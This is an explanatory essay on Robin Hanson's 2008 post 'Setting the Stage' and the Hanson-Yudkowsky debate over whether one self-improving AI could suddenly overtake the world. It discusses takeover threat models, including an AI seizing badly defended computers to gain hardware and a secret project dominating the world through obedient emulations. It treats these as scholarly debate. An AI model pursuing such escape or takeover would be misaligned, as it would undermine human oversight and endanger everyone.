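# Robin Hanson's "Setting the Stage": what he and Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed on and disputed in the AI-Foom debate

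## What the post says and what both men were said to accept

"Setting the Stage" is a short post that the economist Robin Hanson published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 18 November 2008. In it he reviewed his argument with his co-blogger, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, about what will happen once people can build machines as intelligent as themselves. Both men expected an upheaval. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that one AI would improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. Hanson thought this very unlikely and expected many machines, firms and people to share in the growth.

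Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who, according to Reason's *Robin Hanson* page, worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. He says he started blogging at Overcoming Bias in November 2006, once he had tenure. The blog was about the systematic mistakes people make and how to correct them. Yudkowsky, its other main contributor, worked at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on how to build an advanced AI that would benefit people.

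The idea they debated goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good observed that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work would also be better at designing machines, and its successors would be better still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's version, called "foom" or "hard takeoff", is fast and local, meaning that one AI or one small project overtakes the world. In a distributed or global takeoff, growth spreads over many parties who trade with and copy from one another. The mathematician Haggstrom (2013) summarized the two men's views. Hanson expected that people would copy human brains into software, and that cheap copies of minds would then transform the labour market and the economy. Yudkowsky gave more credence to an AI that builds a smarter AI, and so on, until within perhaps weeks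 or even hours it can take over the world.

### Where the post falls in the debate

Despite its title, "Setting the Stage" came after five preliminary posts, four of them Hanson's. It is the sixth chapter, in the prologue, of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the book in which MIRI collected the posts.

On 12 November Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools were so good at improving one another that it planned to work in secret until it could burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The next day he offered a real case, Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s and meant to use its tools to build better ones. On 15 November Hanson argued that Engelbart's team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything", and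 asked why anyone should expect more of a small team of AI minds. On 16 November he listed factors that make the winner of a competition win by a lot or a little. Yudkowsky answered on 18 November with "The Weak Inside View", which defended reasoning about causes where history offers no close precedent.

Sources differ on when the debate began. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, dated the blog debate from June to December 2008, and the book contains a Yudkowsky post from that June. The organizer of a later rerun on the site LessWrong, in *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, treated Hanson's posts of the preceding week or so as background and began with "Abstraction, Not Analogy", from 19 November. The book's main sequence of forty-three posts, which includes guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, starts later still, with Hanson's "AI Go Foom". The book dates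 that post 10 November, which must be a misprint, since Hanson quotes "Setting the Stage" in it. The two men met again for a live debate in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson thought the result "probably says little" about him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

The post runs to fewer than five hundred words. Hanson first listed seven points on which "we seem to agree". They disagreed modestly about timing, since he expected brain emulation to succeed before hand-coded AI and thought Yudkowsky expected the reverse. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. He traced both differences to the abstractions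 each man relied on and to how far each trusted his own analysis. He closed by asking Yudkowsky to show how his analysis led him to expect such an AI, and to expect it soon.

The book version changes one term, replacing "singularity" with "intelligence explosion" where Hanson's original Overcoming Bias post, *Setting The Stage*, has "differing views on singularity". The change isn't quite neutral, because Hanson used "singularity" for any sudden jump in the growth rate, including those from farming and industry, and Yudkowsky complained two days later that to use the word so broadly was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

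### The seven agreements

Hanson began by writing that machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, worth considering now. With that granted, neither man could win by calling the subject fanciful or the stakes ordinary. Hanson already believed this. Earlier in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he had predicted a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and he thought the economy might afterwards double every week to month. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2013), sided with Hanson on the condition that superintelligence came at all, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible. The word "almost" left some room for disagreement about precedents. Hanson counted four (animal brains, humans, farming and industry), while Yudkowsky would compare a self-improving AI in scale only with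 the dawn of life.

Hanson next said that he and Yudkowsky both saw two feasible routes to machine intelligence. People might program it directly, which Hanson called hand-coding, or they might scan a particular human brain in detail and run a computer model of it, which is brain emulation. (The systems that later arrived, which learn from data, don't fit either description neatly.) Since both men accepted that machine intelligence could be built, the question about the two routes was how likely each was to come first.

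Hanson wrote that hand-coding would rest on "a few big and lots of little insights", a description both men could accept while emphasizing different halves of it. He had just attributed Engelbart's failure to the thousands of small insights that useful tools need, which usually build up across a large community. Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that intelligence is mostly about architecture and that "architecture is mostly about deep insights". By Hanson's own reasoning, this difference matters for who wins. His post of 16 November included "lumpy design", the principle that competitors differ more in quality when quality depends on a few crucial choices.

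On timing, Hanson wrote that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, even if progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. That made the subject urgent enough to discuss without committing anyone to a date. This is the only one of the seven points that includes a number, and its attribution to Yudkowsky looks the weakest. Yudkowsky wrote in "The Weak Inside View" that he had long made only qualitative predictions. In a comment under that post, Hanson described him as thinking hand-coded AI *likely* in the next few decades. That view is compatible with Hanson's point, since Yudkowsky could expect AI soon for reasons other than the rate of progress, but then the agreement covers very little of what each man believed about timing.

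Hanson's fourth point was that many people say silly things about the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to try to believe the opposite. A bad argument for a fast takeoff is not evidence against one. Yudkowsky admitted that he might be prejudiced against "the Kurzweilian crowd", the followers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates trends in computing far into the future. Yudkowsky had once made such extrapolations himself, but he decided they were silly and gave up numerical forecasts altogether. That looks a little like the overreaction Hanson was warning against.

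Two of the points of agreement concerned method. The first was that mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with fitting trends and drawing crude analogies. Having accepted this, Hanson could not dismiss Yudkowsky's theorizing merely because it was theory. The second was that long-term historical trends suggest something about the future, though not strongly, so Yudkowsky could not treat history as irrelevant and Hanson could not treat it as decisive.

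Last, Hanson wrote that some people should be thinking about how to create "friendly" machine intelligences. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has explained that Yudkowsky calls an AI "friendly" if it would use its vast intelligence to improve human welfare instead of pursuing some arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

Hanson had reason to put the word in quotation marks. His post of 16 November, "Friendliness Factors", was about how far the best of several rival firms making lawnmowers or cell phones would outdo the rest. In the first version, he called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor severely dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected in the original thread on Overcoming Bias that he himself used the word for an AI's terminal values (what it wants for its own sake) and its final behaviour. He said a mind more powerful than any other could be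 perfectly friendly if it didn't go around killing people or telling them what to do. He added that the post should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff", and that if Hanson really thought this was what friendliness meant, Hanson showed "very little familiarity with my positions". Hanson apologized and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list and proposed several more.

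A commenter in the same thread went further, arguing that friendliness is a separate question from the number of winners, because either a single winner or a whole economy of competitors could do irreversible damage. Hanson did not fully answer this in his new sentence, which described one competitor dominating and so "forcing you to worry about its 'friendliness'". Domination was still the reason to worry. On that reading, someone who thinks a single dominant AI improbable has less reason to work on the problem. The agreement that "some" people should work on it is also modest. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that most problems are best left until they appear in substantial form, though there could be exceptions. That is consistent with wanting a few people to work on the problem early, but it is very far from Yudkowsky's priorities.

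### How much the list can prove

Hanson wrote the list alone, as a summary of his own "current state of mind", and he qualified nearly everything he attributed to Yudkowsky with "seem". The book includes one comment by Yudkowsky on the post, in which he doesn't object to any of the seven points. "You give me too much credit," Yudkowsky wrote, explaining that Good had suggested the intelligence explosion, that numerous AI researchers believed something similar, and that he had hardly invented the hard takeoff himself. Hanson answered that he hadn't meant to suggest otherwise. But he found earlier descriptions "pretty hand-wavy" compared with the detail usual in the economics of growth, and asked for the best available presentation so he could criticize it.

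I would normally take Yudkowsky's silence as some sign of assent, since he had bluntly corrected Hanson over a single word two days before.

 

Yudkowsky objected to misreadings when he noticed them, but he doubted that he and Hanson understood each other at all. In a comment on "AI Go Foom", he told Hanson that they were viewing the problem from extremely different angles, and that Hanson wrongly expected to know what Yudkowsky would say next. The list is therefore good evidence of what Hanson would concede, but weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky believed.

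Both men could also accept a statement without agreeing on how to use it, as the two points about method show best. One was that historical trends are merely suggestive. In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if his series of growth jumps failed to continue. Hanson gave that a probability of roughly a quarter to a half, or "only one or two bits of surprise". He did treat trends as merely suggestive, then, but he still gave the old pattern at least even odds of continuing and reasoned from it.

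Yudkowsky would not bet against someone who in 2008 extended Moore's Law, the steady growth in computing power, to 2015. But he would not extend it past the arrival of superintelligence, because human engineers thinking at human speed had produced the trend. If better minds running a million times faster replaced them, he thought progress ought to speed up, whatever the earlier trend. Both men could thus call trends weak evidence, but Hanson meant that forecasts based on them should be trusted less, while Yudkowsky meant that such forecasts no longer apply after a certain change in the trend's causes.

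The point about deep insights and crude analogies is even looser, because nobody defends crude analogies. The difficulty was in deciding which comparisons were crude. Hanson had compared a self-improving AI with Engelbart's team, and on 20 November Yudkowsky called the comparison "a flabbergasting notion" and a sign that the two men thought about the problem in completely different ways. Hanson replied that he was drawing on ideas from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had vetted over decades, and that these were "not just some arbitrary list of prior events".

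## The largest disagreement: could one AI suddenly overtake the world?

Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful", and he wrote that Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. Yudkowsky's comment on the post neither confirmed nor corrected the figure attributed to him.

Both men expected growth to speed up enormously, but they disagreed about where it would happen. Yudkowsky described Hanson's picture as a "collective FOOM", in which AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy improve together. The motion for their 2011 live debate, as Hanson recorded it, stated the disagreement more plainly than his post had. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial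 revolutions did. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it.

### What would have to happen

The 2008 wording is narrower than that motion. It requires a single hand-coded system that rises suddenly and without warning to overwhelming power. A future could be disastrous and still not qualify. In a comment on his post "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky imagined many AI projects advancing in step, trading with one another, then jointly consuming the biosphere without caring about people. That wouldn't qualify, because no single AI would have overtaken the others. Carl Shulman, one of the guest authors, asked Hanson about a secret government project with a six-month lead in brain emulation, which might use its obedient copies to impose a world regime. That wouldn't qualify either, because nobody would have hand-coded the minds. Shulman asked for a probability, but Hanson gave no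 number, replying that the methods of control under discussion didn't seem remotely sufficient for such a regime.

"Suddenly" and "without warning" also turned out to be separate conditions. Near the end of the debate, in "What Core Argument?", Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to world-beating in roughly a week. He guessed that this meant its capability, measured as something like economic output, would grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. An AI that could beat all of the world's roughly ten billion people must be about ten billion times as capable as one person, and it presumably starts out far less capable than one person.

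Yudkowsky said that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and further growth after that. The next day he added that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of. In that version, the lack of warning depends more on the builders' secrecy than on the AI's speed.

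Hanson gave no deadline and didn't say whether he was assuming that hand-coded AI would arrive before brain emulation. He expected emulation to come first, and he later remarked that in a world of emulations an AI would have many more strong creatures to beat. Some of the gap between 1% and 10% may therefore come from the two men's modest disagreement about which technology would come first, not from disagreement about how an AI grows.

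### How one AI could pull ahead

"Setting the Stage" ended with a request for Yudkowsky's argument. When Yudkowsky didn't answer, Hanson wrote a version for him in "AI Go Foom". In this version, a machine intelligence can rewrite all its source code and redesign its hardware, whereas people understand their brains so poorly that they mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts. A mind with no fixed limit on its capacity can also keep improving indefinitely, slowly while it is dumb and faster as it gets smarter. All else equal, the machine should therefore grow faster than a human brain, and the faster-growing system eventually wins, whatever its initial disadvantage. If its advantage in self-improvement is large enough, a single computer could go within days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

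The last step needs more support, because Hanson had compared the computer with a single human brain. To take over the world, it has to outgrow billions of brains, their tools and perhaps other AIs, all learning from one another.

Yudkowsky's correction was about the growth itself. He thought of it in terms of optimization, the power to find rare good designs among a huge number of possible ones. Evolution optimized brains, and brains optimized tools and sciences, but nobody has yet used science to redesign the brain. An AI that used its ideas to get better at having ideas would be improving the source of its own improvements. He compared this to pushing a wheelbarrow. If the wheelbarrow moves at constant speed, a graph of its position over time is a straight line. If its speed is proportional to how far it has already gone, the graph is an exponential curve. For a self-improving AI, he expected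 a curve "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)".

Yudkowsky borrowed the letter *k* from nuclear physics to describe the threshold. Roughly, *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. His example in ". . . Recursion, Magic" was an optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) working on its own code. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for more speedups. The total gain goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8%, but it can never pass 25%, because 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + ... = 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. Here *k* is 0.2. When *k* is above 1, each round of improvements is larger than the one before, and a computer might get through the rounds very quickly. Yudkowsky noted that in a sphere of plutonium past the point called prompt critical, a *k* of only 1.0006 can double the neutron output in a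 tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky's best real example, Eurisko, stayed below the threshold. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat built this program in the 1980s, and it could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for revising rules. It won a war game championship without having played a human before, but its improvements soon stopped, even with Lenat helping to prune them. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. That may be right, but it leaves open how much insight would have been enough. He had no way to calculate this, and in "Hard Takeoff" he said he didn't believe any mathematics could predict the course of a foom quantitatively.

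Hanson found the feedback argument unpersuasive for another reason. He wrote that dozens of things in a real economy speed one another up, yet the economy usually grows at a steady exponential rate. Anyone can build a model that predicts explosive growth by choosing two factors that help each other and leaving out diminishing returns. A real foom needs a feedback loop "much stronger than contrary muting effects".

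Yudkowsky argued from evolution that diminishing returns would not set in too early. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and it didn't take a thousand times as much selection to get from one to the other. He also saw no reason for returns to fall off just past the human level, since human thinking has so many visible flaws. People spend most of their effort on red herrings and silly ideas, and he guessed that correcting this alone would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that seeing a flaw in something doesn't mean knowing how to build it, just as he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

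Even if Yudkowsky was right about the curve, other AIs might be on it too. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", he explained why he expected only one. He argued that if two AIs see the same apple and each forms its own concept of it, they in effect think in different languages, even if they run the same code. The barrier is much higher between AIs with different designs. An AI would find it easier to learn from raw data than to buy another's knowledge, and easier to improve its own code than to adapt the improvement for sale, so most of its gains would not spread to other AIs.

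Yudkowsky also thought that small leads could become large ones. Brains in the human lineage grew about fivefold over five million years, while an AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes by renting computers or taking over badly defended ones. A head start also matters more for a faster mind, since one running at ten thousand times human speed can do about a year of thinking in fifty minutes. His example was a race between emulations, but the arithmetic applies to any mind that fast.

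### How a lead could leak away

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool to test this kind of story without any AI in it. In "Fund UberTool?" he wrote that one type of tool "aids" another when people use the first to improve the second. Sometimes tools aid each other in a circle, and if the circle is short and the aid is strong, they all improve quickly together. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. He wrote that such storms usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

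Engelbart had come closest to starting one on purpose, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern tools demonstrated would have helped Engelbart much, since he would still have lacked the many small insights behind them.

Yudkowsky's explanation, in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", was that a mouse and a text editor help people write down ideas but not come up with them. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing effort spent struggling with the typewriter, the 20% gain he expected would really be 2%. Yudkowsky's second calculation was close to Hanson's own reasoning. If a firm makes only 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, a 50% improvement in its own work becomes a 0.5% improvement overall. So both men thought Engelbart could not have outpaced a world he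 depended on. But Yudkowsky believed that an AI might do for itself the intellectual work that Engelbart had to get from everyone else.

Hanson thought this was an old mistake. In "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay he quoted during the debate, he complained that futurists keep imagining space colonies, factories and thinking machines that depend far less on outsiders than anything in a modern economy does. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but so do small groups that trade, and he expected the traders to stay far ahead.

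His post "Friendliness Factors" developed the same idea by listing causes that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Lumpy design, described above, widens it, and so does cumulative advantage, where earlier wins help a competitor to win again. The gap narrows when information leaks let rivals copy the leader, when shared standards make the leaked information easier to use, and when firms buy from one another, so that the winner's suppliers gain too. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life, mainly because information had become much leakier, and he expected this to help in future.

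How quickly a project could overtake the world depends on how much its improvements leak to others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a project has a millionth of the world's capability and doubles it every day, while the world doubles its own every 30 days. The project needs about 20 more doublings than the world to catch up, and it gains 29/30 of a doubling on the world each day, so it catches up in about 21 days. If some of its improvements leak, so that the world doubles every two days, catching up takes about 40 days. If enough leak that both grow equally fast, the project never catches up, because it stays at a millionth of the world's capability however fast it grows.

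Commenters on the original Overcoming Bias thread disagreed about how easily information leaks. One challenged Hanson by citing Google's ranking algorithm and the investor James Simons's methods as secrets that had not come out. Another replied that Google had described its algorithm in a public patent, though it kept many details secret. Rivals of an AI project might likewise learn its main idea but lack the details that make it work.

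Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list, so they disagreed only about how strong each would be for AI. Yudkowsky's most important addition was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its structure. He thought recursivity, cumulative advantage and large differences in design explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. In the illustration, recursivity would determine how fast the project doubles, and leaks would determine how fast the world follows. Yudkowsky talked mostly about the project's growth and Hanson mostly about the world's, which may be one reason they so often seemed to miss each other's point.

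When they discussed sharing directly, Hanson argued in "Shared AI Wins" that almost every new technology starts in a wide variety of styles and then settles on a few. He expected visionaries to produce incompatible designs, as they had by 2008, and thought commercial developers would try much harder to match standards. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on how steep progress was. If it was smooth enough, nobody would pull far ahead, even by working in secret. If it was somewhat steeper, as he thought it would be for nanotechnology, a leader who kept everything secret would dominate, but sharing could prevent this. He expected AI to advance in sudden jumps, so that a project could share its work for years and then take over after one more discovery. Hanson replied that any technology can look winner-take-all if people expect others to treat it that way, so Yudkowsky needed some further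 reason to think AI was special.

### Later versions of the two cases

Yudkowsky returned to the question in his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked why the leading country doesn't keep pulling further ahead if knowledge helps produce more knowledge, and answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing faster than Australia, at about 8% a year compared with about 3%, because it could easily adopt what others had already discovered. Chimpanzees could not acquire human genes, so they fell further and further behind humans.

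This is very close to Hanson's account of leaks. Yudkowsky also said he respected Hanson's argument about standards. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their makers shared improvements. He now found a takeoff spread over many AIs "not completely unthinkable", but he still leaned towards a local one, mostly because he expected very large returns when an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself. In an extreme case that even he found implausible, whoever finds a simple trick has superintelligence five seconds later. A rival is unlikely to find the same trick in that time, so leaks would hardly matter. He also warned that a distributed takeoff could leave people out, since new ways of thinking would not transfer easily to biological brains.

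Hanson, too, had narrowed his objection. He later wrote on Overcoming Bias that he had always found it plausible that machines would eventually be better at pretty much all mental tasks, but that he found it hard to accept a "local explosion" by a single machine from a single project.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quoted a long passage on this from Hanson's book about an economy of brain emulations. Hanson argued against a scenario in which a tiny team finds a big innovation in the architecture of its AI, which quickly leads to others. Within days to months, the AI is better than the rest of the world combined at innovating or at stealing resources. Hanson said the scenario reminded him of a comic-book villain's plot. He wrote that its advocates must believe that some very powerful set of innovations is waiting to be found, and that one team could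 find it first and keep it secret for long enough.

Hanson gave fifteen arguments against the scenario, most of them against the first of those beliefs. He argued that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, and that brains are like cities and economies, in which having a lot of good detail matters more than the overall plan. He also argued that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which could have taken off past some threshold without much change in the brain. If so, Yudkowsky's best precedent for a sudden lead is a case of many minds learning from one another. But Hanson put all this into one dense paragraph, and a reader who checked the citations found that they didn't support such strong assertions. Muehlhauser agreed with that reader, though he counted Hanson among the best-informed critics of a local explosion. The arguments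 also overlap and have no probabilities attached, so nobody could use them to work out a figure below 1%.

The engineer and writer J. Storrs Hall, commenting on the same passage, agreed that a foom was unlikely but expected a different feedback loop. Once people saw that AI worked, money and talent would pour in, as they had into aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris, and the faster results would attract still more. Because this would happen across a whole industry, progress could become very fast without any one project becoming dominant.

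### What the event could prove

Suppose Hanson's estimate had been exactly 1% and Yudkowsky's exactly 10%. If one AI did suddenly overtake the world, that would favour Yudkowsky by 0.10/0.01, or ten to one. If it never happened, that would favour Hanson by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to one. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right would then be about 52% confident in Hanson, barely up from 50%. Hanson described Yudkowsky's estimate only as "over 10%", so it could have been much higher. If it had been 50%, the event's absence would favour Hanson by about two to one. But neither estimate has a deadline, so it isn't clear when anyone could say the event had failed to happen.

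Yudkowsky himself supplied better tests by listing developments he thought would not occur. In one, programmers push an AI that hardly modifies itself to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly. In another, specialized AIs, none more competent overall than a person, form an economy in which they trade knowledge and skills and grow rich together. Either development would be evidence against his view long before anyone could rule out a takeover.

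## The deeper disagreement: whose methods to trust and who had to argue

Hanson thought the two estimates differed because he and Yudkowsky used different methods, and above all because they relied on different abstractions. An abstraction, in his sense, is a description that leaves out some details so that people can compare different cases.

Hanson described his own style as applying standard methods to unusual topics. Most old AI researchers thought success at hand-coding was many decades off, and he accepted their estimate. Trend projections put brain emulation two to six decades away, so he guessed that emulation would come first. He relied mostly on ideas from people who study economic growth to judge whether one AI could overtake the world, although he had also trained in physics and philosophy. He wrote that Yudkowsky relied on his own abstractions, which few other analysts had adopted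 and which had no record of success across many different events.

Yudkowsky more or less accepted this description. Three weeks later he wrote, "Unvetted abstractions go kerplooie, yes they do indeed." But he doubted that Hanson's abstractions were any safer when applied to minds unlike human ones.

### Four jumps in growth

Hanson's main evidence was four past jumps in growth, which he dated to roughly 600 million years ago (animal brains), two million (humans), ten thousand (farming) and two hundred (industry). Between jumps, growth was steady. Judging by the earlier intervals, he thought another jump was perhaps already due. He expected it to take a few years at most and to bring doubling times of a week to a month. Yudkowsky put the current doubling time at sixteen years, so growth would become roughly 200 to 800 times faster.

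This is an outside view, a prediction from the record of similar cases. Hanson held it tentatively, giving a chance of a quarter to a half that the series would fail to continue. His "one or two bits of surprise" came from those probabilities, since −log₂(1/2) = 1 and −log₂(1/4) = 2.

The series alone can't explain his estimate of less than 1% for a single AI overtaking the world. If that event would break the series, it could account for at most one in 25 to one in 50 of the ways Hanson thought the series might break. If it would fit the series, the record of growth rates is no evidence against it, because the world economy could double every month with one AI in charge or with millions of competing firms. Hanson also needed a claim about who gains from a jump, and for that he relied on his point about leakier information. In his February 2013 post *Foom Debate, Again*, he called the past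 jumps a "useful, if weak" guide to how equally people would share the gains from the next one. There were only three past jumps, and Yudkowsky didn't think farming belonged on the list.

Yudkowsky had already objected in June 2008 that Hanson seemed to predict a one-month doubling time whether the next big invention was a superintelligence or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. That had to be much too slow for the superintelligence and much too fast for the drugs. Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional. It was an average over whatever might come next, and he didn't claim that every invention would have the same effect. That is a fair defence, but it means the forecast is little guide to what would follow if the next invention were a self-improving AI, the case Yudkowsky cared about.

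### Yudkowsky's weak inside view

An inside view predicts from a model of how the particular case works. Yudkowsky thought it could be very strong when every part is predictable, as when engineers plot the path of the first moon rocket before launch. He recommended the outside view for ordinary projects, where planners are too optimistic and unforeseen troubles are common. But he thought the outside view failed for something truly new, because people would only argue about which past cases were similar. The best anyone could do then was to picture the causes at work and draw loose conclusions where one side had much more support. He called this the weak inside view.

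When Hanson and Yudkowsky met at a conference in Oxford, Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves. Yudkowsky was surprised, because it hadn't occurred to him that his view ought to produce numbers.

Yudkowsky's rule was to distrust any trend extended past a change in its causes. This was his complaint about extending Moore's Law beyond the arrival of superintelligence, and he thought Hanson's series had the same fault. He asked why the jumps had happened, why they had resembled one another, and whether the same causes were still operating. Someone could extend the line without answering, he wrote, but shouldn't be surprised if it broke. House prices had risen for a long time and then fallen, without even a large change in the underlying causes.

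The rule is sensible, but it had no track record either. Yudkowsky wondered how often his kind of reasoning had beaten simple extrapolation when the two conflicted. He couldn't think of a historical case, though he added, "Perhaps I only lack history."

### What counts as similar to a hammer

Hanson disliked Yudkowsky's contrast between "surface" analogies and deep causes. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", on 19 November, he explained why with the example of a hammer. A person needs to know its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil to work out how hard it hits, but its texture and colour to decide whether it would look good on a wall. A decorator could therefore treat a hammer and a mask with the same colouring as similar, while someone packing a tool kit could not. Hanson's point was that a feature's relevance depends on the question, so no feature is deep or shallow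 in itself. For the creation of machine minds, he claimed, the suitable abstractions came from academic studies of innovation and growth.

Yudkowsky commented that the dawn of life as a whole resembled nothing earlier in history, yet its atoms still behaved like all other atoms. Someone who understood the parts could have predicted a whole that nobody had seen before. Hanson replied, "have I completely failed to communicate here?" He had offered a long list of ways to reason, and he thought Yudkowsky had merely repeated the choice between analogy and causal modelling.

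In his fuller answer, "Whence Your Abstractions?", Yudkowsky asked how anyone knows which features to keep. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky replied that a thin ten-foot pin has very little of either but is hard to fit in a tool kit. Once someone mentions shape, everyone agrees that it matters, because they can picture packing the kit. In his view, people choose and correct their abstractions by thinking about causes. He also noticed that none of Hanson's examples involved learning something new about hammers by grouping them with other things, whereas Hanson was trying to learn about self-improving AI by grouping it with farming.

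Yudkowsky was right that listing sudden speedups together doesn't justify grouping them. Hanson was also right that every comparison leaves something out, including Yudkowsky's own talk of "optimization", and the two points are compatible. In his best reply, made in the comments, Hanson gave at least a causal reason for the grouping. He said that Yudkowsky's scenario was about the growth of a mostly self-contained system whose capacity depends mainly on knowledge, which is the kind of system growth economists study.

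### Testing ideas near and far

On 3 December Hanson turned his preference into a general rule, "Test Near, Apply Far". He argued that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them first where evidence is plentiful. He considered the far future the worst place to try them out. An astronomer who proposes a new kind of matter to fill the great voids in distant space, for example, should next look for some nearby.

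Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have foreseen human intelligence using only abstractions that someone could have tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it decently. The concession matters because the rise of humans was one of Yudkowsky's two precedents. Still, an observer without evidence would have had many untested theories to choose from, most of them wrong.

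Yudkowsky's other objection was that passing a test may prove less about a theory than it seems. He had read a growth model in which people make new ideas by combining old ones three at a time. A hundred ideas allow 161,700 such combinations, so the economy runs short of people to explore ideas long before it runs short of ideas. He argued that history tests only this shortage of people. Any theory in which ideas outnumber the people to exploit them would fit the same data, so the mathematics of combinations adds nothing to the forecast.

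Yudkowsky then applied Hanson's standard to Hanson's own work. Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers do the work, in a paper called "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence". Yudkowsky complained that the model contained no minds faster than human ones, and asked how many new assumptions a standard model could take before it too became "unvetted". He thought a model of his own needed fewer. Suppose computing power doubles every eighteen months with human researchers. If the researchers run on the latest chips, the first doubling still takes eighteen months, but the next takes nine, then four and a half, and the infinite series ends after 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months. Yudkowsky wrote his version as dy/dt = e^y, with the solution y = −ln(C − t), which also becomes infinite at a finite time, C. He believed in the speedup for as long as Moore's Law would otherwise have lasted,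 but not in the infinity.

Hanson answered that he had discussed communities of fast emulations elsewhere, and that research labs care about more than their workers' speed. He added that specialists could judge which model had better support, but most readers could not. The two men looked for a referee. Yudkowsky proposed James Miller, the debate's other guest author. Hanson doubted that Miller had done much research on growth and proposed his own colleague Garett Jones, who already knew and liked Hanson's paper. Yudkowsky said he distrusted economists' judgement on this question because all their experience was with humans.

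### The burden of proof

At the end of "Setting the Stage", Hanson wrote that it was up to Yudkowsky "to show us" how his analysis made a sudden, single, superpowerful AI "more likely than it might otherwise seem". Hanson acknowledged that Yudkowsky might still persuade him.

There is a good case that Yudkowsky was the one who had to argue. Hanson had already written four posts, and only Yudkowsky could explain the abstractions he had worked out in private. He also predicted growth far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would have estimated, and a reader who accepted every such theory until someone refuted it would soon believe many false ones.

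The phrase "might otherwise seem" assumes a starting point, and they disagreed about that too. Yudkowsky argued that some startling forecasts are "antipredictions", like telling a man he won't win the lottery. The man demands evidence because he thinks his chances are fifty-fifty, since he either wins or doesn't. In the same way, Yudkowsky argued, a takeoff within a week sounds like a bold claim only because humans think slowly. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, and those numbers are close together on a scale running from the shortest physical times to the age of the universe. Yudkowsky admitted that this was a naive version of the argument. It depends on choosing that scale, and it concerns only how fast a foom would go if one happened, so it can't shift the burden of proof on whether one would happen.

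A simpler objection is that an estimate of less than 1% is a confident claim and needs support as much as an estimate of more than 10% does. In forecasting, unlike in a trial, neither side wins just because the other fails to prove its case. Hanson did support his figure, but his closing sentence made it look like the default in the absence of any argument.

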